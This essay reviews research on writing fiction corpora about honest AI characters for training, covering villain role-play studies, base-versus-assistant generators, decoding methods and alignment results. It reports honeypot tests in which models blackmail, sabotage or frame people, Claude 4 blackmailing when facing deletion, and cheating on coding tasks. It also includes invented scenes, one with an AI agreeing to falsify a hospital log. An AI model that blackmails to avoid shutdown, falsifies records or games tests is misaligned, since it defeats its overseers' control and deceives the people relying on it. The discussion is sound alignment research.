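A story about integrity needs a wrong choice with some appeal and a right choice with some cost, since an easy refusal is little evidence of honesty. An assistant could easily turn the hospital premise into this:

> The records manager mentioned that the log could be tidied up before the inspection. "I can't do that," said the system. "The inspectors need to know what happened." The manager thought about it and nodded. "You're right. I don't know what I was thinking." The inspectors thanked the system for its honesty and kept it running.

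A filter that checks the AI's conduct would pass this scene. But the manager gives no reason to alter the log, and almost any character would refuse. The same moment could also go like this:

> "He never got any penicillin," the manager said. "I checked. So who does it help?" The system said the log was for the inspectors. "They'll switch you off on Thursday, and we'll be back on paper. Last time that was nine days, and a man on Ward 4 got somebody else's insulin." The system had the records from those nine days. It restored the allergy and reported the error, and on Thursday the wards went back to paper.

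This manager wants to get through an inspection, but the argument is about patients, so a conscientious AI would have to take it seriously. Honesty also has a downside here for both the AI and the wards.

The ratio from the persona selection model gives a rough idea of the difference. If an honest character would refuse the weak offer 99% of the time and a self-serving one 95% of the time, the ratio is about 1.04. If they would refuse the strong offer 95% and 30% of the time, the ratio is about 3.2. If each story counts as independent evidence, it takes three refusals of the strong offer to favor honesty by more than 20 to 1, and 73 refusals of the weak one.

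### From paragons to villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistants play characters of different moral quality. They took scenes from an existing collection based on novels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each character to one of four moral levels. The top two levels are moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, and flawed but good people. The third is egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. The lowest is villains, such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon, who actively try to hurt people. Only 2.6% of the characters in the full dataset were villains, so the researchers drew a balanced test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level.

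Each assistant received a character profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform the part as an expert actor. A model acting as judge then listed the places where the performance contradicted the profile and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the severity ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating and T is the number of turns the character spoke. The last term makes up for the extra chances to slip in a long dialogue.

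The models included versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and several from Chinese developers. On average they scored 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Neither changing the prompt from "you are playing" to "you are" nor letting the models reason before answering made much difference.

Scores fall by 0.59 from paragons to villains. A performance loses that much for a little over one extra point of severity, so the villains had about one more minor slip each. The effect is modest but consistent. Most of the drop comes between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, which matters for a story corpus because many tempters are egoists. The records manager, for example, does not want to hurt a patient and just wants the inspection to go smoothly.

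Yi and colleagues also averaged the penalties by character trait. Among villains, hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters had some of the highest penalties, at 3.52 to 3.55, compared with 3.33 for cruel ones. Kate, the cold manipulator in *East of Eden*, was among the five hardest villains to play, while the violent, impulsive Begbie in *Trainspotting* was among the five easiest.

Yi and colleagues describe a common failure in which models replace manipulation with open aggression. In one scene, Maeve, a fairy queen and master manipulator, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid demon king. In the novel, she tries to seduce him. Claude Opus 4.1 instead had her call him an "arrogant fool", after which he raged, shoved her and threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and small provocations. It lost 8 points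 for inconsistencies, and Claude lost 16.

For a story corpus, aggression could be a worse fault than blandness because it's harder to notice. If a records manager shouts and pounds the desk to get an AI to alter a log, a judge model might score the scene as high drama, even though the shouting gives the AI no reason to alter it.

### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the drop in scores, but they can't establish that because they tested only finished assistants, with no base model or checkpoint from before safety training. Subtle villains may simply be harder to write, since a liar has to deceive another character while letting the reader see the lie. They also report no scores for the novelists' own dialogue, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from the material or the judge.

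Some of their figures also fit the explanation poorly. They single out Claude as strongly aligned and especially weak at villains, but in the tests without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 from paragons to villains, only slightly more than Grok 4 Fast's (0.72) and Qwen3-Max's (0.71). And of the ten most common traits, loyalty had the highest penalty at every moral level, though there is no obvious reason why safety training would suppress it.

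A better test compares the same model before and after a stage of training. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OLMo 3.1 at 32 billion parameters in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles for 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had the model act out scenes with three characters at a time. GPT-4o judged how well the dialogue matched the profiles and how good the story was. In the table, a moral cast has at most one immoral character and an immoral cast has two or three.

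| Checkpoint | Fidelity, moral casts | Fidelity, immoral casts | Story quality, immoral casts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.9 | 13.4 | 26.7 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 16.7 | 7.0 | 40.0 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 7.6 | 42.7 |

Preference training cut fidelity to immoral casts nearly in half and slightly improved it for moral ones, which is good evidence that post-training causes at least part of the problem. The earlier checkpoint wrote villains that were truer to their profiles, but its stories were much worse.

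The timing also suggests that raters' general taste for pleasant characters is responsible more than refusals are. The first checkpoint had probably already learned to refuse some requests, and it still played immoral characters fairly well. But preference data can contain safety examples too, and Jun and colleagues didn't train a version without them. They also had no base model for comparison, so the effect of supervised fine-tuning is unknown.

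Their other results are harder to interpret. In single-question interviews, immoral characters scored lower than moral ones for all five models tested, but nearly all of the gap came from toxicity control, one of the five measures. That measure presumably marks characters down for toxic language, so a villain who spoke in character would lose points. Qwen3-8B's immoral characters scored slightly higher than its moral ones on consistency with the persona.

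Jun and colleagues also rewrote moral characters as immoral ones, and the scores for their scenes fell from 38 to 16 for the largest Qwen model. However, scenes with characters who were immoral from the start had scored 30, so much of the fall may come from the rewriting. For instance, giving a famous hero a villain's goals contradicts what the model has learned about that hero. Changing only the characters' motivations caused about half of the fall, which suggests that models have particular trouble with villains' motivations.

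### Refusals, softening and the developer's own rules

Assistants now rarely refuse to write ordinary fiction. Russell and colleagues sent five of them 51,360 requests based on published stories, including horror and crime, and got 24 refusals, or about one in 2,100. A model wrote the requests as short summaries, and these may have left out the most disturbing details. Even so, a developer who gets weak villains from a current assistant is probably getting few open refusals.

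Hyperstition AI had more trouble because of its subjects. Aaron Silverbook had planned its second corpus around a being that keeps to Anthropic's constitution "despite pressure to do otherwise", so the stories needed characters to apply that pressure. For two of the principles, "No Racism" and "Minimize existential risk", the natural antagonists are an outspoken racist and someone trying to end the world. The models were reluctant to write either, and the team got usable stories for these principles only some of the time.

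Both villains come close to what refusal training targets, since one would use racist language and the other would plan mass killing. The records manager doesn't, so Hyperstition's experience may not show how models handle ordinary temptations. The team didn't report how often the models refused and how often they wrote a weaker villain instead. A corpus's villains could easily be least convincing in the stories where the principle at stake is most serious.

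A refusal is easier to detect than softening, in which the assistant weakens the villain, temptation or danger without saying so. A simple program can find a refusal, discard it and count it as a failed draft, but a softened story is complete and has nothing obviously wrong with it. For example, a villainous manager may give in too quickly, apologize, or turn out to have been testing the AI all along.

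*RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models stick to assigned roles, specifies a villain who must not soften. Lord Malachar, an undead king, must stay threatening and contemptuous, must not become sympathetic or cooperative, and must reject any offer of friendship or redemption. Violations of these rules are useful signs of softening to look for in a draft, though the rules suit a fantasy tyrant better than a hospital administrator. A good tempter is often friendly and may be partly right. For the manager, a better criterion would be that nobody in the scene fully answers the argument about the paper charts.

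A third possible cause is the developer's own instructions. Dearnaley's rubric rules out powerful AI adversaries, and Anthropic's drafting rules exclude quotes in which Claude departs from its constitution. If an assistant follows such rules and writes an AI that never hesitates, the lack of inner conflict isn't a sign of safety training. Switching to a base model won't help, because a wavering AI character would fail the same checks.

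To find the cause, a developer could replace the AI in the premise with a human clerk and leave everything else the same. If the clerk is seriously tempted and the AI isn't, the cause is probably either the rules about AI conduct or the assistant's own expectations of AI characters. Running the AI version again without those rules would show which. If the manager's argument is weak in both versions, the assistant is probably softening it.

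To help measure the softening, the developer can show readers the scene up to the AI's decision and ask whether a self-interested clerk would accept the offer. If 5% say yes, the temptation is about as weak as in the first hospital scene, and if 70% do, it's about as strong as in the second.

### Dark settings and predictable endings

Assistants have little trouble describing a dangerous place. Russell and colleagues classified the settings of 88% of Gemini's stories as bleak and oppressive, a higher share than for any other writer in the study, including the humans. The same stories had the tidiest endings. A story can be set in a hospital with flickering lights and a storm outside and still have no real risk in its plot.

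*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a story keeps its ending uncertain. After each sentence, a model guessed the ending 100 times, based only on the text so far, and another model compared the guesses with what actually happened. The share of wrong guesses measured the tension at that point.

In the last fifth of the story, 61% of guesses were wrong for fiction from *The New Yorker*, compared with 31% and 38% for two collections of amateur stories and only 22% for stories by ten models at the top of a creative writing leaderboard. The models also resolved uncertainty faster. After a peak in tension, *New Yorker* stories kept about half of that tension over the next ten measurements, while the models' stories kept less than a quarter.

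The leaderboard's own judge, Claude Sonnet 4, didn't penalize this. It gave stories by GPT-5.2 and two recent Claude models between 82 and 84 points out of 100, compared with 79 for *The New Yorker*. A developer who relies on such a judge could therefore fill a corpus with high-scoring stories that have no suspense. The measure from Sui and colleagues also needs more testing, because the five readers who mostly agreed with its ranking of tension rated only six stories.

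Better planning makes assistants' stories more tense. Sui and colleagues took the structure of a professional story, combined it with a new idea, and had a model plan each step, including what to hide from the reader and for how long. This closed about half the gap in average tension between the models' stories and those in *The New Yorker*. The models were the same kind of assistant as before, so part of the problem comes from how people ask for stories, not from a fixed limit on what assistants can write.

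A story about a good AI will always be somewhat predictable, because the developer has decided in advance that the AI will do the right thing. A model that predicts "it reports the error" will be correct every time. But the consequences can still be hard to predict. In the second hospital scene, a reader might expect the inspectors to be impressed and let the system keep running, as they do in the first. For this kind of corpus, it would make more sense to measure how often a model can predict what the AI loses by being honest.

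### Generators trained for darker fiction

Some companies already sell models that write harsher stories. Latitude Games' *Wayfarer 12B* introduces a model for the company's text adventure game, AI Dungeon. Players had complained that modern models were too nice and never let them fail or die. Latitude says training on human preferences steers models away from darkness and conflict. AI Dungeon's help pages describe a successor, Wayfarer Small 2, as specialized in combat, injury and harsh consequences, in a world where people generally aren't very nice.

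These are a seller's descriptions, but the complaints are at least consistent with Jun and colleagues' results. It's doubtful that such a model would write a good records manager. It has learned to hurt the player, which is closer to the aggression in Claude's version of Maeve and Erawan than to persuasion. If everyone in its stories is unpleasant, its characters are uniform too, in a different way. It's also far smaller, at 12 billion parameters, than the assistants that Anthropic or Hyperstition AI used.

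Training on literature may suit the task better. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a writing tool developed with professional writers, reports earlier complaints that assistants' writing lacked subtext and had overly moralistic, predictable endings. Newer models seem to write better, and in one recent experiment, models fine-tuned on the works of particular authors imitated those authors successfully in blind tests with expert judges. Russell and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding that readers preferred the models' writing to that of expert human writers, and they cite evidence that this kind of training leads models to reproduce passages word for word. The experiment tested prose style in short pieces, so it doesn't show that the models write better villains.

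A developer with its own base model could also train a writing assistant without refusal examples or preference training. The results for OLMo suggest that its villains would probably match their descriptions more closely, but its stories would be less well made. Such a model might also comply with dangerous requests unrelated to fiction, so the developer would have to keep it internal and limit who can use it. The effort may not be worth the trouble if the softening comes from a preference for pleasant writing, because supervised fine-tuning on other assistants' stories would still pass that preference on.

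Choosing a different ordinary assistant is simpler. In Yi and colleagues' test, GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 for villains, higher than the average model scored for egoists, although it ranked only tenth in general chat. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top in chat but scored 2.48 for villains. Those models are now more than a year old and the ranking has probably changed, but a developer could repeat the comparison in an afternoon with current models and a few dozen tempters.

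### Do the stories need real temptations at all?

rhorst makes a respectable case that stories used for training don't need to be good as stories, and only need to contain a pattern of acceptable conduct that the model can generalize. Hyperstition supports this with its tentative finding that blunt, repetitive statements worked better than its fiction. The team came to suspect that its stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for training, and compared the target model to a baby that prefers very simple plots. If that's correct, effort spent making a character like the records manager subtle is wasted.

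Strong opposition also carries risks. The target model trains on every sentence of the story, including the manager's, and a good argument for altering a log is still good when the AI rejects it. The persona selection model offers some reassurance, since the argument comes from a human character and is little evidence about AIs. But a story in which the AI's honesty puts the wards back on paper records could teach the target model that honesty harms patients, particularly if the narrator never explains why the AI reported the error anyway.

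Quantity might also make up for weak temptations. If 73 softened stories provide as much evidence as three strong ones, a developer could generate more softened stories. Tice and colleagues generated millions of documents for a few thousand dollars.

That argument depends on which bad character the stories need to rule out, though. The calculation assumed a self-serving character who would accept even the weak offer 5% of the time. A character who is honest when honesty is easy and lies only under real pressure would refuse the weak offer exactly as often as a truly honest one. The ratio would then be 1, and even a million softened stories would provide no evidence against this character. Distinguishing the two requires a story in which the character is under real pressure to lie.

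Developers have good reason to worry about that second character. Claude 4 used blackmail in a test where the AI was about to be wiped, which is much stronger pressure than anything in an ordinary chat. Still, this reasoning may not describe training well, and a model trained on enough simple stories about honest AIs may stay honest under pressure too.

An experiment could settle much of this. Tice and colleagues made matched documents by swapping the AI's good choice for a bad one. A developer could instead keep the good choice and vary the temptation, writing a weak and a strong version of each of a few thousand premises, both at the same length. The developer would then train one model on each set and test both models in situations where they would lose something by being honest.

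## Can the two be combined?

A developer who wants a base model's variety and an assistant's control can use both models on the same story. The models can take turns working on a whole draft, alternate word by word, or both contribute to the probabilities used to choose each word.

### Drafts from one model, corrections from the other

In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) tested a method called Base-Refine. A base model sees three examples and writes a new item in the same format. An assistant then edits each item separately, and is told to keep the concept but fix errors and make the item more realistic. For math problems, the prompt told the assistant to correct mistakes, remove ambiguity and leave the theme alone. The base model therefore supplies the ideas, which tend to be repetitive when they come from an assistant. Editing can also save drafts that a filter would discard, but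 the developer has to pay to edit every draft.

The tasks covered emails, newsgroup posts, school math problems, coding questions and two kinds of question-answering data, but not fiction. Zhu and colleagues measured variety by averaging the similarity in meaning between all pairs of items, so lower numbers mean more variety. The table shows three of the tasks, with drafts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

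| Average similarity | Assistant alone | Base model alone | Base drafts edited by Llama's assistant | Base drafts edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 0.421 | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.302 |
| Emails | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.406 | 0.356 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.246 | 0.162 | 0.134 | 0.285 |

Editing didn't reduce the variety of the math problems, and it made them much better training data. A small model answered 21.8% of 500 test questions correctly before training on any of the problems, and 22.4% after training on 1,000 from the base model alone. It scored 29.8% when Llama's assistant had edited the problems and 35.8% when GPT-4o had. When an assistant also wrote the drafts, the scores were 25.4% and 30.8%. Using the base model's drafts therefore added about five points, and editing added more. The paper's headline figure, a 101% improvement over assistant-written data, is less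 reliable because it uses a score of 17.8% for that data, while another table gives 22.4%.

The emails are a closer match for stories. Llama's assistant removed more than half of the base model's advantage in variety when it edited them, while GPT-4o preserved nearly all of it. But GPT-4o's edits made the newsgroup posts more alike than posts Llama's assistant wrote from scratch, even though GPT-4o preserved the variety of posts drafted by a smaller base model. It's hard to see a rule in these results, so a developer should measure similarity before and after editing instead of trusting a particular editor.

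Zhu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to pick out one generated item mixed with three real ones. Random guessing would fail 75% of the time. GPT-4o failed 74.5% of the time on the base model's emails and 82% after Llama's assistant had edited them. The 82% rate means GPT-4o picked a real email more often than chance would predict, probably because the edited emails were more typical than real ones, which would be a fault in a story corpus.

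### What an edit could do to the hospital story

Suppose the base model has drafted this version of the records manager's offer:

> "Nobody reads the log," said Dunmore. He had his coat on. "I read it, and I retire in March." The system said the allergy was back on the chart. "Then what's the log for? My wife was on Ward 4 last time they shut you off. They lost her twice." The system said it would change the entry. It was raining in the car park.

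The only serious fault is that the system agrees to falsify the log. An assistant asked to improve the scene and correct the AI's conduct might return this:

> "No one ever reads the log," Dunmore said, his coat already on. "But someone could," the system said, "and they deserve the truth." Dunmore thought of his wife, who had spent an anxious night on Ward 4 during the last shutdown. "She'd have said the same," he admitted.

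The AI's conduct is now correct, but the edit has softened the temptation in two places. The hospital no longer loses a patient twice, and Dunmore gives up his argument without getting an answer. The edit has also brought back the assistant's voice, in the remark about truth, the long breath and the improving weather. A similarity score might not reflect these changes, since the plot is still about a retiring manager with a wife on Ward 4.

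This example is invented, but assistants do make changes of this kind to essays. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and an expert's feedback on each. It compared the students' own revisions with revisions by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students made small changes in many directions, while the assistants made large changes in a shared direction and produced essays unlike any the students had written, even when told to make minimal edits. One student had concluded that perhaps America wasn't ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

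The expert feedback may have encouraged larger changes than a request for grammar fixes alone would have, and the findings on essays may not apply to fiction. Still, an instruction to edit lightly does little to protect a writer's voice. Anthropic's rewriting layer carries a similar risk, but Claude writes the drafts that layer edits, so there is less of another writer's voice to lose.

A developer could limit the damage by asking the assistant to list each phrase it would change and the replacement, instead of writing a new version. A program would then reject any change to the manager's lines. In the draft above, one replacement is enough: "The system said it would leave the entry alone and report it." The text after that sentence no longer fits, because it was written for a system that had agreed. The developer could cut that text and let the base model continue from the corrected sentence,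 though the base model might undo the correction a page later.

### Choosing a writer for each word

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combine a base model with the assistant built from it while the text is being written. Their system, BACO, runs both models on the same text, and a small program called a router selects which one writes next, switching only between words.

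The best router uses two rules to choose which model writes the next token. If the assistant's most likely token is punctuation or formatting, the assistant writes it. Otherwise, the router checks the probability of the base model's most likely token. If that probability is below a threshold, many continuations are plausible and the base model writes; if not, the assistant does. With a threshold of 30%, for example, the base model would write the name after "The manager's name was", where its most likely name might have a probability of 4%. The assistant would write the word after "a penicillin", where "allergy" might have a probability of 80%. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the text.

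Most of the tests used Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues plotted variety against quality for each method as its settings changed, and measured the area under the curve. BACO averaged 0.403 over three tasks and many measures, compared with 0.261 for the best competing method, 0.186 for the assistant alone and 0.098 for the base model alone. A router that chose at random came surprisingly close on one benchmark, with 0.451 against 0.474 for the best router, but its gains were mostly in wording and it did much worse on measures of meaning.

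Four expert raters found BACO's answers more varied than the assistant's for 79% of prompts on one benchmark and 64% on another. They also rated BACO's answers higher for quality, which is surprising because quality is supposed to be the assistant's strength. Both scored about 5.9 on an automatic measure of quality, whereas the assistant had scored 7.6 at its default settings in a preliminary test. This suggests that the raters saw the assistant at a higher temperature than a developer would normally use.

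Wang and colleagues measured how much long-form stories differed in their turning points and emotional intensity. BACO's stories varied substantially more than the assistant's at comparable quality. But quality here meant how predictable the text was to the assistant, which does not measure whether a story is interesting.

With the same router, pairing the Llama 3 and Llama 3.2 assistants scored only 0.014, compared with 0.474 for pairing the base model with its assistant. Changing the threshold presumably had little effect because the two assistants would have written much the same thing. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' evidence that different assistants repeat each other's plots.

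A drawback for stories about temptation is that the base model's share of the writing falls as the text grows longer and the next word becomes easier to predict. In the hospital story, the base model might choose the town and Dunmore's name but leave most of his argument to the assistant. Wang and colleagues suggest varying the threshold by position in the text, but for these stories it might be better to vary it by speaker, with a high threshold for Dunmore's lines and a low one for the AI's. High thresholds also make the system more likely to stop early, but a program can detect short outputs and restart them.

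### Mixing the probabilities

Peeperkorn and colleagues proposed a method called conformative decoding, in which the assistant stays in charge and the base model adjusts its choices. At each step, the program first applies top-p sampling to the assistant's distribution, with p at 0.95. It then scores each remaining token x as

score(x) = γ log p_assistant(x) + (1 − γ) log p_base(x)

and turns the scores back into probabilities. With γ at 0.5, both models count equally. Suppose the assistant gives three words probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the base model gives them 30%, 30% and 40%. The third word drops out at the first step, and the other two end up at about 77% and 23%. The base model can therefore make an unlikely word more common, but it can't bring back one that the assistant has nearly ruled out. If that word begins the manager's best argument, the argument stays out of the story.

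Peeperkorn and colleagues tried this with γ at 0.5 on the Reddit story ideas they had used to compare base models with assistants. Variety within a story idea rose for four of the five models, but for Llama 3.1 one measure of word variety fell. They call the improvements "significant but modest". Measured quality stayed the same or rose slightly, but they measured it by whether the generated stories resembled human ones in overall meaning, which wouldn't catch a weak ending. In early trials, mixing the probabilities before removing unlikely tokens gave more variety but often produced poor text. They also write that a higher γ would increase variety, but in their formula a higher γ gives the assistant more weight, which should reduce variety.

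The mathematics of preference training helps to explain what the mixing does. If the trained distribution is proportional to p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), then mixing it with the reference model in the same way gives

p_ref(y)^(1−γ) × [p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)]^γ = p_ref(y) × exp(γ r(y)/β)

Training with a larger penalty, β/γ, would have produced the same result. In the earlier example with ten plots, setting γ to 0.5 is like doubling β from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the effective number of plots from about 2 to nearly 7. The calculation applies to whole stories and assumes that the base model is the reference, so real mixing, which is done token by token, will only roughly match it. Mixing also weakens everything the raters rewarded, including good endings and honest AI characters.

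Another approach combines the models' parameters instead of their outputs. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes replacing some of an assistant's layers with the corresponding layers from before post-training. The result depends on which layers the developer restores. The relevant tests used questions with many correct answers, so they provide little evidence of how the method would affect a plot.

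### How far can an assistant get alone?

Many developers can't get a suitable base model, but there are easier ways to make an assistant less repetitive. In a method called verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the assistant for five answers and a probability for each. They reason that an assistant asked for one story gives the most typical one, but will give a typical spread of stories if asked for a distribution. The prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%, which increases variety further.

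Given the opening "Without a goodbye", ordinary requests kept producing stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's curt email about moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song. Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In a poem test on an open model, it kept about 67% of the base model's variety after preference training, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

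The improvement for stories was smaller when people judged it. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), ratings for pairs of stories rose from 2.74 to 3.06, while a plain request for a list scored 2.76. Later work suggests that asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling no better than a request for a list of answers, and sometimes worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct ones when it was asked for answers alone and 87% when it was also asked for probabilities. As the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) implies, the assistant shouldn't make the final draw, so a program should choose from the list instead.

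Verbalized sampling might help with villains who give in too fast. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. When the model listed several possible replies at each turn and the program drew one, the person being asked resisted more, sometimes changed their mind, and gave amounts closer to what real people gave. A developer could write the manager's replies in the hospital scene this way.

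*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses randomness from outside the model throughout. The assistant first names the decisions that will shape a story, such as its setting and narrator. For each decision in turn, the assistant lists options and a program picks one at random. The assistant then writes the story that the choices describe. For the hospital story, one decision could be the manager's reason for altering the log, and the next could be what the AI loses by refusing.

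Geng and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on fiction requests from real users, generating 128 stories for each and ignoring the weaker ones. On a measure similar to the effective number of plots, the full method scored 10.1. Making each choice without regard to the earlier ones reduced the score to 8.4, and letting Claude choose from its own lists reduced it to 6.8. The first comparison is useful for projects like Hyperstition AI's, which drew its ingredients independently. Models that followed instructions better also produced more varied stories, so the method should improve as assistants do. The researchers measured eight features of each story, including its premise, tone and resolution, but not whether its characters spoke differently from one another.

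Developers who train their own assistants can reward variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several such methods. DivPO, for example, favors good but rare answers when selecting training pairs, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. A reward for rarity works like a negative α in the formula for raters' familiarity bonus, so it counteracts the sharpening. Wang and colleagues warn that retraining a model for variety can damage its safety and helpfulness, whereas changing only how the developer samples from it leaves the model unchanged.

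### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer needs | Closest test to a story corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-and-refine | Text from a base model and any assistant | Emails and newsgroup posts |
| Word-by-word routing (BACO) | A base model and its assistant running together, with token probabilities for the best router | Long-form stories |
| Conformative decoding | Token probabilities from a base model and its assistant | Stories of up to 500 tokens |
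| Restoring layers | The weights of both models | Open-ended questions |
| Verbalized sampling | Text from an assistant | Short stories |
| Gacha Decoding | Text from an assistant and a random number generator | Fiction requests from users |
| Post-training for variety | Weights and a training budget | Varies by method |

Draft-and-refine is the only method in the table that lets an outsider combine a base model with Claude, for example by having Claude edit drafts from DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base. Some of BACO's routers work without token probabilities, but they still need to switch between the models in the middle of a text. Anthropic could use any of these methods with its own models.

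None of these papers reports a test on stories about AI characters. Most of their measures also give higher scores when stories differ more from each other, so a corpus about a thousand different managers who all back down immediately could score well. A developer who tries any of these methods should also ask readers the question about the self-interested clerk. For draft-and-refine, asking it about each scene before and after the edit would show how much of the temptation the assistant had removed.

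## Does the choice of generator change the model trained on the stories?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains separate copies of the same model on base-written and assistant-written stories and compares the results. Developers have published results from one kind of generator at a time. Most of these results show that machine-written documents about AI can change how a model behaves, at least on some tests, but the experiments differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell from them which kind of generator to use.

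### Anthropic's stories

The only known result for base-written stories comes from an early experiment by Kutasov and colleagues. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with a model trained only on the transcripts. They tested both models on honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that tempt an AI to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They report that the story-trained model misbehaved significantly less, but give no number in the text of their post. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar dilemmas, so the model had generalized from something broader.

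The researchers added the later set of stories, many of which were simply about difficult conversations with users, to a mix of other documents, many of them about Claude's constitution. Blackmail and other honeypot failures fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the same mix without the stories. The best reported result came from a large set of constitution documents that emphasized positive stories, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. An appendix describes a corpus of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, that cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

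Even if we knew who wrote the later stories, these figures couldn't show whether they were better or worse than the early ones, because Kutasov and colleagues measured the early stories against no documents at all and the later ones against a model that had already learned from the constitution documents. They think the stories' emphasis on psychological health mattered, but they allow that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. If so, a developer could use whichever generator is cheaper.

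### The same documents in two laboratories

Tice and colleagues used assistants to write documents in which an AI faces a dangerous choice. They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with these documents making up about 1% of the training text, and asked each model thousands of questions with one good option and one bad one. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good choices. On questions drawn from a textbook, for which they had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

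Post-training narrowed the gap from 36 points to 25 because the ordinary model improved. After both models had gone through the same fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the other. Surprisingly, a model pretrained on documents about bad choices was worse than the ordinary one before post-training (51%) but better afterward.

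OpenAI tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good choices (340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about bad choices, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks. It left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

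On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models scored in the expected order, but much closer together. On five of seven chat tests, whether the documents were about good or bad choices made little difference. Documents about bad choices led to better results on a test of concern for human well-being, while those about good choices led to better results on blackmail. In tests where the models worked as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

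OpenAI used a version of the blackmail scenario that Anthropic used, and its result broadly agrees with Anthropic's. Both sets of documents, including the one about bad AIs, made blackmail substantially less likely than no documents did. OpenAI suggests that reading either kind may make AI misconduct more salient to the model. Anthropic can't rule this out for its early stories, because the model it used for comparison had no extra documents to read. If most of the benefit comes from raising the subject, it hardly matters who writes the stories, or even whether the AI character behaves well.

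The two companies' post-training also differed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that specifically rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Baines and colleagues show that such details can have a large effect. They trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules rather than seek the highest profit, then had the models assign ships to trade routes. After fine-tuning on 8,192 examples that fit either motive, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when 164 of the examples favored profit instead. In a different model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

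One generator's advantage could disappear in the same way. Even if a developer found that stories written by a base model worked better after a short round of chat training, they would not know whether those stories also worked better in a finished product.

### Are stories the wrong form?

Tice and colleagues also tested both of Hyperstition AI's corpora, the retold classics and 28,872 of the stories about angelic beings (346 million tokens). They added each to the last part of pretraining for a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose earlier training text was filtered to remove most discussion of AI. That model chose the bad option 31% of the time without added documents and about 2% of the time with the scenario documents. Both story corpora did far worse than the scenario documents. Hyperstition AI bases its tentative view that blunt, repetitive statements work better than readable fiction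 on this experiment.

Telling the model that it was one of the angelic beings did help, and it then scored better than the ordinary model, which had trained on unfiltered text and no stories. But filtering alone had already lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the stories.

Tice and colleagues suspect that the scenario documents did well partly because they described the same situations as the test questions. A commenter on their LessWrong post was surprised that the stories hadn't worked better, and suspected the same cause. A model trained on the stories had to apply a lesson from a story about a village healer's companion to a question about an AI designing its successor. The improvement on the textbook questions counts against simple memorization, but those questions had the same two-option format and concerned the same kinds of risk.

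Another likely reason is that most of the text in these corpora wasn't about how the AI or angelic being behaved. The being was often not the main character, and much of the text described scenery and plot. If a twentieth of the text described the being's behavior, 346 million tokens of stories would contain about 17 million tokens of such description. The angel stories also averaged about 12,000 tokens each, nearly five times the length of Anthropic's later stories, which did improve model behavior. A short story in which a hospital's records system has to make a decision on the first page would devote much more of its text to the system's behavior than a novel in which the system is a minor character.

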